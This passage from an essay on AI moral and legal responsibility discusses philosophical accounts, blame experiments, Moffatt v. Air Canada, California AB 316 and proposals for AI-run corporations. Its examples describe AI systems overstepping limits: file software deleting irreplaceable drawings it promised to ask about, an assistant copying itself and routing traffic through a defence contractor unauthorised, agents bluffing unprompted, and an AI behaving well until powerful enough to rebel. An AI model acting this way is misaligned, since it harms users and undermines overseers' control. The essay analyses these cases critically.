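Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe proposed in 2020 that philosophers stop asking whether artificial systems can be moral agents and ask instead how far, and in what ways, to include them in practices that normally assume moral agency. The answer could then differ from one practice to another. The owner might have good reason to ask the software for an explanation, which could help her prevent another loss, but no reason to punish it. But the reasons for including something in a practice often depend on its capacities. For example, asking a system for an explanation has little point if it cannot give an accurate one.

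Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2009 that people cannot observe one another's minds directly, so they treat others as moral agents because of how they appear. On this view, an artificial system that appears to be a moral agent may have a kind of virtual responsibility. He later paid more attention to the people AI systems affect, and argued that responsibility also involves being able to explain a decision to them. The second idea is more useful to the owner. Appearances can mislead, as her software's promise did, but she needs an explanation whether or not the software is a moral agent, and the firm can be obliged to provide one.

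Drawing on sociology and anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency depends on whether others treat something as accountable, so the same system may be an agent for some people and not for others. They reject the idea that agency is something an individual system has more or less of. They invite users to ask whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure, whether they consider it truly answerable, and whether they would give it a gift and expect one in return. If these questions sound absurd, they say, AI "agents" do not yet have agency in the social sense. They think it will make sense to speak of such agency only when people or the law consistently hold AI systems accountable.

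They also warn against "agency washing", in which a company promotes its product as an agent to avoid blame for what it does. The danger is real, but it raises the same problem as the scarecrow. If being treated as accountable were enough, a firm whose advertising led everyone to blame its software would have made the software accountable, and the charge of agency washing would be mistaken. Timaite and Castelle could reply that a practice of accountability must achieve certain things, such as getting repairs made and preventing further harm, and that blaming the software achieves neither. This is a good reply, but it brings back the question of what the software can do when people blame it.

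### Is correcting an AI system criticism or adjustment?

Fleig-Goldstein uses a scale from the biologist Michael Levin to compare ways of changing a system, of which turning a dial and giving reasons are only two. A mechanic has to alter a clock's parts to change what it does. A trainer can change a pigeon's behaviour with rewards, without touching its neurons. People can often change one another just by giving good reasons. A system's place on the scale depends on the most efficient method that reliably works on it.

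The file software seems open to several kinds of correction. An engineer can block the delete command, the firm can train a new version on customers' ratings, and the owner can type "Those were the only drawings of that house." The owner's message looks like criticism, but it may work only because the owner sounds displeased. Fleig-Goldstein cites research showing that dogs put on a "guilty look" when they expect a scolding, even if they have done nothing wrong, so a response that looks like guilt may only be a reaction to displeasure.

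One way to find out whether the software responds to reasons is to keep the tone of the complaint the same and change the reason. The owner could tell one copy of the software that it should not have deleted the drawings because no other copy of them existed. If it responds to this reason, it should also ask before overwriting a unique file, since that would destroy the file too, but go on clearing true duplicates without asking. She could tell another copy of the software that the deletion was wrong because it slowed down the network during office hours. That copy should wait until the evening to delete files, but need not ask about duplicates or originals. If both copies start asking about everything, they have reacted to the complaint and not to the reason.

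In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested the related ability to predict how people respond when someone breaks a norm. They wrote 450 scenarios and had people label the likely emotions and reactions of the norm-breakers and observers. The six language models they tested predicted too much punishment, often including sanctions where people expected nobody to do anything. The models also agreed less with human judgments when the observer was socially more distant from the norm-breaker. A system that predicts reproach too often might apologise and become cautious whatever it is told. But the models were predicting other people's reactions, so the study does not show whether models change their own conduct for the reasons people give them.

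Another sign would be that a system defends a norm when someone else breaks it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, people who adopt a norm often become motivated to enforce it as well as to follow it. So if the file software had really adopted the norm of asking first, it might object when another program was about to delete unapproved files. But most firms would not want their software to reproach people, because customers are paying for a tool. If current systems lack such attitudes, that may be partly because firms don't want to build them in, and not only because they can't.

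Dorsch (2025) applies the idea of mindshaping to social robots. He suggests that a robot shaped in this way might learn to represent mental states, keep up with changing social norms and regulate itself by them. It could then meet the criteria for moral and legal personhood. Dorsch thinks this is a reason for caution, because we would have to look after such a robot's welfare, and this would divert care that we already owe to people, animals and the environment.

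His suggestion extends McGeer's view that blame can help produce the capacity it calls for. But blame can do this only if its target keeps what it learns. Current models do not keep learning while people use them, so Timaite and Castelle say that blaming one may seem pointless. The owner's remark might still be criticism within a single conversation if the software changes its plan because of what she said about the drawings. A saved note carries her reason forward if a later session can apply that reason to new cases, but the note works more like a dial if it only adds a fixed step before every deletion.

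Even software that responded to her reason would not have shown that it deserved resentment. It would have shown that it was worth arguing with, which is most of what answerability requires. The accounts disagree about what else accountability takes:

| Account | What decides the matter | The file software |
|---|---|---|
| List | Whether it can judge right and wrong, has the information it needs and controls its choice | Nobody has shown that it meets these conditions, so the firm should accept liability before the software handles irreplaceable files |
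| Floridi and Sanders | Whether it is an interactive, autonomous and adaptable source of good or harm | Accountable in their sense, so people may modify or withdraw it, but not responsible |
| Fleig-Goldstein | How far it keeps to the norm as this becomes harder, and whether it can improve | One deletion does not settle it; repeated failure after correction would count against its competence |
| Dennett | Whether it can examine and change its own beliefs and aims, and whether reasons move it | Not responsible if its explanation has nothing to do with how it works |
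| Véliz | Whether it can feel | Not responsible if it feels nothing, however well it predicts the owner's distress |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | Whether its values have the right kind of history | Not responsible, because engineers gave it its values |
| Behdadi and Munthe | Whether there is good reason to include it in a given practice | The owner may have reason to question it but not to punish it |
| Coeckelbergh | How it appears to people, and whether someone can explain its conduct to those it affects | It may seem responsible, but the owner still needs an explanation from the firm |
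| Timaite and Castelle | Whether people or the law consistently hold it accountable | Not yet accountable, and calling it an agent may shield the firm |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | Whether it has moral control, and who should have made it safer | Probably not to blame; the firm must close the control gap and is to blame if it was negligent |

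## How do people and the law assign responsibility for AI conduct now?

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be accountable for anything, but people who lose money or files because of one already get angry, complain and sometimes sue. Psychologists have studied whom these people blame, and courts and legislatures have begun to decide who must pay.

### Whom do people blame?

In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Bertram Malle and colleagues compared how people judge a robot and a human in the same dilemma. A train with no brakes is about to kill four miners. A repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. Across two online experiments with 316 participants, people held the robot to a somewhat different standard than the man. They more strongly expected the robot to switch the train, and they blamed it more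 than the man for not doing so.

Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart asked whether such blame depends on what people think the machine knows. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), 347 participants read about an AI system, whose sophistication varied, that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. Participants who were more willing to say that the system knew of the risk were more willing to blame it. The more sophisticated the system was, the more participants blamed it and the less they blamed its human user.

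In a second experiment, *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer told 513 participants about an agent that knowingly ran a risk of serious harm. The agent was a person, a group or a robot, and the harm either happened or did not. Participants gave all three roughly similar ratings for wrongness and blame. They were mostly unwilling to say that the robot "knew" of the risk only in a manner of speaking, though they had that option. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people sense the danger of excusing the responsible humans.

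The owner of the architecture practice is therefore not unusual in saying much the same about the employee, the company and the software. But participants may mean different things when they rate "blame". One may feel indignant at the robot, while another may mean only that the robot, rather than the weather, caused the harm. These studies also predate ChatGPT, so the participants were judging imagined machines and had no experience of a chatbot that apologises. People who use language models every day might answer differently.

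### Attributing a mind without expecting it to be rational

In related experiments, researchers test whether people take Dennett's intentional stance towards robots. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that these experiments measure only whether people attribute beliefs and desires to a robot, not whether they expect it to act rationally on them.

The most developed questionnaire, the InStance test, presents 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. In one, iCub leans towards an opponent's cards while the opponent is looking away. Participants move a slider between two descriptions, that iCub was trying to cheat and that it briefly lost its balance. Someone who moves the slider towards cheating has apparently attributed a desire to the robot, but the test does not measure what she expects it to do next.

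Datteri finds the same gap in brain-imaging studies. Chaminade and colleagues (2012) scanned people playing rock-paper-scissors against a human, a humanoid robot that supposedly had a strategy, and an agent that supposedly played at random. Two areas of the brain responded only to the human opponent. But telling players that a robot has a strategy doesn't show how they think the strategy guides its moves.

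Suppose two people watch a robotic vacuum cleaner with a low battery. Both say it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. The first assumes it will do whatever is most sensible. The second assumes only that it follows a fixed rule of turning towards the room where it believes the station is when it wants to recharge. Both predict that it will turn towards the kitchen. But the second person could add another rule, such as one that makes it turn in a full circle and stop under certain conditions, and she would not consider that behaviour irrational. Datteri suggests that ordinary people may well think of robots in this second way, since they know that somebody designed them, but he leaves the question to experiment.

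The owner's complaint depends on her expecting the software to act sensibly on its intentions, an expectation the second observer lacks. If she attributes an intention to ask to the software but thinks that intention could lead to any behavior, she only learns more about how the software works from the deletion. A high score on the InStance test is therefore no evidence that people hold robots to the intentions they attribute to them. Kneer and Stuart's studies come closer to such evidence because their participants did find fault. But a participant can say that a robot knew of a risk without having expected it to act sensibly on that knowledge.

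Datteri suggests a 1995 study by György Gergely and colleagues as a model for better experiments. They repeatedly showed twelve-month-old infants a ball that curved round an obstacle to reach its goal. A second group saw the ball take the same curved path with nothing in its way. The researchers then removed the obstacle for both groups. Infants in the first group were more surprised when the ball curved than when it went straight, even though they had already seen it curve. They seem to have expected it to take the shortest route available.

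A version for adults and robots would measure the missing expectation but not criticism, because people can be surprised by something without criticizing it, as when a coin lands heads ten times in a row. Researchers would also have to ask participants whether the robot should have acted differently and whom they would complain to.

### How courts find an intention

Judges have to decide cases before psychologists have settled such questions. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that judges don't need to establish what was in anyone's mind, and that intent in law is a tool for deciding who is bound by an agreement, how much blame an act deserves and when someone owes others extra care.

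Contract law fits this description best. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. American statutes on electronic transactions apply similar reasoning to automated systems. A company can be party to a contract that no human reviewed, because it chose to use the system to make contracts. On this approach, the file software's assurance could bind the firm that sold the software, whatever the model was disposed to do.

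Courts also impute intentions to companies. They may treat an employee's state of mind as the company's, or add together what several employees knew. The records company's account manager knew about the promise, and its technician knew that files were disappearing. A court that combined their knowledge could find that the company knowingly broke its promise, even though no individual employee knowingly did so.

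Gervais and Nay extend this account to criminal law, where it is less convincing. They note that juries normally infer intent from circumstances, and cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Joseph Morissette had taken spent bomb casings from a government range and sold them, and he said he thought they were abandoned. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he really believed this. The jury could learn about his belief only from evidence, but the belief itself still mattered. A court that infers intent in this way treats conduct as evidence of an actual state of mind, as a realist about agency does. The court in *Lucy* instead imputed intent, letting a reasonable observer's interpretation decide the question.

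They accept that criminal law is the harder case and reject the idea that a machine can be guilty. In their view, prosecutors should instead look for recklessness in the people who deploy a system despite knowing that it poses a serious and unjustifiable risk.

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to find out whether AI agents behave in ways that courts take as signs of purpose. In the first, an agent had to build a working server with a login system while the test environment introduced faults, such as missing software and corrupted settings. Over fifty trials, the agent kept trying new methods and never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. They invented contract terms and bluffed about their budgets, although nobody had instructed them to.

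This evidence is suggestive but modest. An agent given only one task has little else to pursue, so it isn't very surprising that it kept its goal. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, also designed the set-up, ran the trials and did the preliminary evaluation with little human guidance. In the file case, persistence would point to the wrong intention, because software that worked around every obstacle to free up space would show a strong intention to free up space but no intention to ask first.

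Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh five factors before treating an AI system's conduct as intentional: how much it chooses its own means, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The same conduct could count as intentional in one area of law and not in another, but responsibility would always fall on the people who developed, deployed or used the system. Gervais and Nay compare this with the law on dangerous animals, which holds the keeper liable whatever the animal intended.

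But if a person or a company is always held responsible, it is unclear why a court should call the system's conduct intentional. The court could ask what the firm promised and what it should have foreseen. Gervais and Nay reply that otherwise everyone involved can use the machine's autonomy as an excuse. That is a real danger, but a court or legislature can also reject the excuse directly.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

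Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after a trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price and applied for the reduction within a week of the first purchase, but did not get it.

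An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The company also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept.

The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this argument to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

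The idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity was therefore Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument. As he reports it, the argument would also have freed the airline from responsibility for its human staff's mistakes. Pettit argues that companies should be held to what their representatives say, which counts against the airline's argument.

Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The company had to explain the chatbot's mistake and pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Rivers did not consider what the chatbot believed or intended, and Air Canada never told him what kind of system it was.

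The decision would be of limited help to the owner of the architecture practice. Moffatt won because the airline had been careless, so a firm that had tested its software thoroughly might have a defence. If nobody was careless on the night the drawings disappeared, the owner might do better to argue that the assurance was part of her contract, since a party that breaks a contract is usually liable even if it took care.

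### Duties for people and companies only

California has since passed a law against the excuse that Rivers saw in the airline's argument. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The bill, AB 316, passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0 and became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes.

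In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's sponsor defends it by citing cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. Gervais and Nay discuss a lawsuit over one such death, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A fourteen-year-old boy took his own life after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot. According to the complaint, the company designed the chatbot to prolong conversations, and it failed to direct him to help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The company replied that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' creative expression and that its outputs were protected speech. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed the case to continue. As Gervais and Nay read the ruling, the court considered what the company could have foreseen and whether its design was unreasonably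 risky, and the chatbot's lack of consciousness did not settle the matter. The ruling came before trial, so it did not establish that the allegations were true.

AB 316 removes one defence but does not by itself make anyone liable. A plaintiff must still prove her case, and a defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. An analysis for the California Legislature explains that senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this. According to a machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants may also argue that other people were partly at fault.

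These exceptions are fair, but they let a careful defendant make nearly the same argument in different words. The file software's maker could not argue that the software acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the software would do, and offer the software's autonomy as evidence. If the firm really had tested everything it reasonably could, the owner might well lose a negligence claim. AB 316 stops companies from blaming their software, but it does not close the responsibility gap where everyone took proper care. For such harms, Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance, shared compensation funds or making businesses liable regardless of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a milder remedy, which would have let courts presume in some cases that an AI system had caused a harm, but it later withdrew the proposal.

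The California law covers people who modify a system as well as those who build or use it, and an experiment shows why this is sensible. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, trained two versions of each of three language models, one on everyday norms about fairness and cheating and the other on those norms inverted. They then gave the models a hundred dilemmas, including some in which an assistant discovers that its user is hiding something, such as an addiction, from a partner. Models trained on the inverted norms tended to justify their choices by self-interest. Standing instructions, like those a business writes when it sets up a chatbot, could suppress this tendency or bring it out. A harmful choice might therefore come from the original developer's training, a later company's changes or a customer's instructions.

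Nguyen and colleagues call the model a "proxy actor". They want auditors to use its stated reasons as evidence about the people and data that shaped it, but they deny that this makes it a moral agent. They think its reasons are useful even if it produces them after the fact. But models often leave out what influenced their answers, so an auditor should trust a comparison between two versions of a model more than either version's explanation.

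### Legal duties for the AI agent itself

When the law places duties only on people, it relies on them to control their systems, but AI agents are built to act without anyone checking each action. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or treating them as persons. Developers would design agents for high-stakes settings, such as government, to refuse illegal instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, whereas earlier scholars had imagined translating a few laws into code.

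A legislature could in this way make asking first a legal requirement, though the software might still have no reason of its own to comply. Attributing an intention to the software does not create such a requirement.

It is also unclear what should happen when an agent breaks its duty. An agent without property cannot pay a fine, so the penalty would fall on the developer or user. The duty would then serve mainly as a specification for developers to build agents that act as a law-abiding person would. Supporters can accept this and still say that the specification is worth having. Without it, when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it, it may be that no one has broken the law, because no human intended the act.

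A second difficulty is that many laws depend on what someone knew or intended. Theft, for example, requires intent as well as the taking of someone else's property. An agent that must obey theft law therefore needs either intentions of its own or a legal substitute for them, perhaps factors like those Gervais and Nay propose. A law-abiding agent can also still let people down. The file software may have broken no law when it deleted the drawings, because the owner had given it access to her drive and told it to make room.

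### A company run by AI agents

A penalty for an AI agent must also reach the right agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because her network has been connecting through a defence contractor's equipment. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and none of the others admits authorising the route through the contractor.

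Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin from thick identification. Thin identification connects each AI action to a human who may have to answer for it. Thick identification picks out a lasting AI agent with coherent goals, so that a penalty can influence the agent that caused the harm. Thick identification raises a legal version of the question of whether the intention belongs to a model, a thread or a larger product.

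One proposal would create a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", owned by humans and run by AI agents. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Existing law already allows some of this. Gervais and Nay note that AI systems can operate limited liability companies in several American states, and Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that make decisions by algorithm.

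The owner of an A-corp would give its AI manager a secret digital key, and the manager could issue more limited keys to other agents. One key might let an agent spend up to $100, and another might let an agent only read settings. A public register would list the A-corp's owners and let other parties check each key within a fraction of a second. Anything an agent did with a valid key would count as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp could not blame a rogue assistant. Arbel and colleagues expect that the law will eventually have to require registration, because people who want to deal anonymously won't register voluntarily and accident victims don't choose whom they deal with.

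The keys would be useful whatever one thinks about agency. If the file software's key had let it list and move files but not delete them, the drawings would still exist.

Thick identity is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues reason that AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the managers of an A-corp will share control only with agents whose goals match theirs. On this account, A-corps that choose badly will lose their assets and fail, and those that survive will have coherent goals and take care to avoid paying damages.

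This assumes that the managers have goals that outlast their current task. The threat of losing next month's computing budget will not deter a manager that is indifferent to it. Arbel and colleagues respond to the charge that they treat AI systems like people by saying that they use "want" only to describe behaviour. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks deterrence requires feelings, but the managers must still behave as if they have lasting goals, and the evidence on how long current agents keep their goals is mixed. Selection would also take time, and failing A-corps could harm people before they disappeared.

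Another worry is that an AI agent might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave, and that an A-corp would help it gather resources in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp's wealth would be visible, so courts could seize it, and that agents with a lawful way to prosper would have less reason to rebel. This reply works better for agents of moderate power than for one that could ignore a court order, the case that worries people most. Arbel and colleagues also address the fear that AI systems will come to control the economy, arguing that governments could tax A-corps and voters could restrict them.

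Gervais and Nay object to legal personhood for AI because it may shift blame away from people who still have control. The A-corp is open to this objection because Arbel and colleagues would give its owners limited liability, so an owner would normally lose no more than she had invested. A firm could put very little money into an A-corp and let it take risks with other people's files. Arbel and colleagues point out that courts can already hold owners liable for abusing limited liability, and they would accept stricter rules if experience showed a need for them. They add that making an owner pay for a harm she could not have prevented deters nobody. Even if that is true, compensation is also meant to help the person who suffered the loss, and compulsory insurance would do that better than an A-corp with no money.

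It also matters who owns the A-corp. If the firm that sells the file software owned it, the owner of the architecture practice could sue the A-corp for the cost of new drawings. But Arbel and colleagues' example is a personal assistant acting for its user, and software that works for the practice might well belong to an A-corp that the practice owned. A client or a neighbour could recover money from that A-corp, but the practice's owner would be claiming her own money if she sued it. She would still have to take her complaint to the firm that sold her the software.
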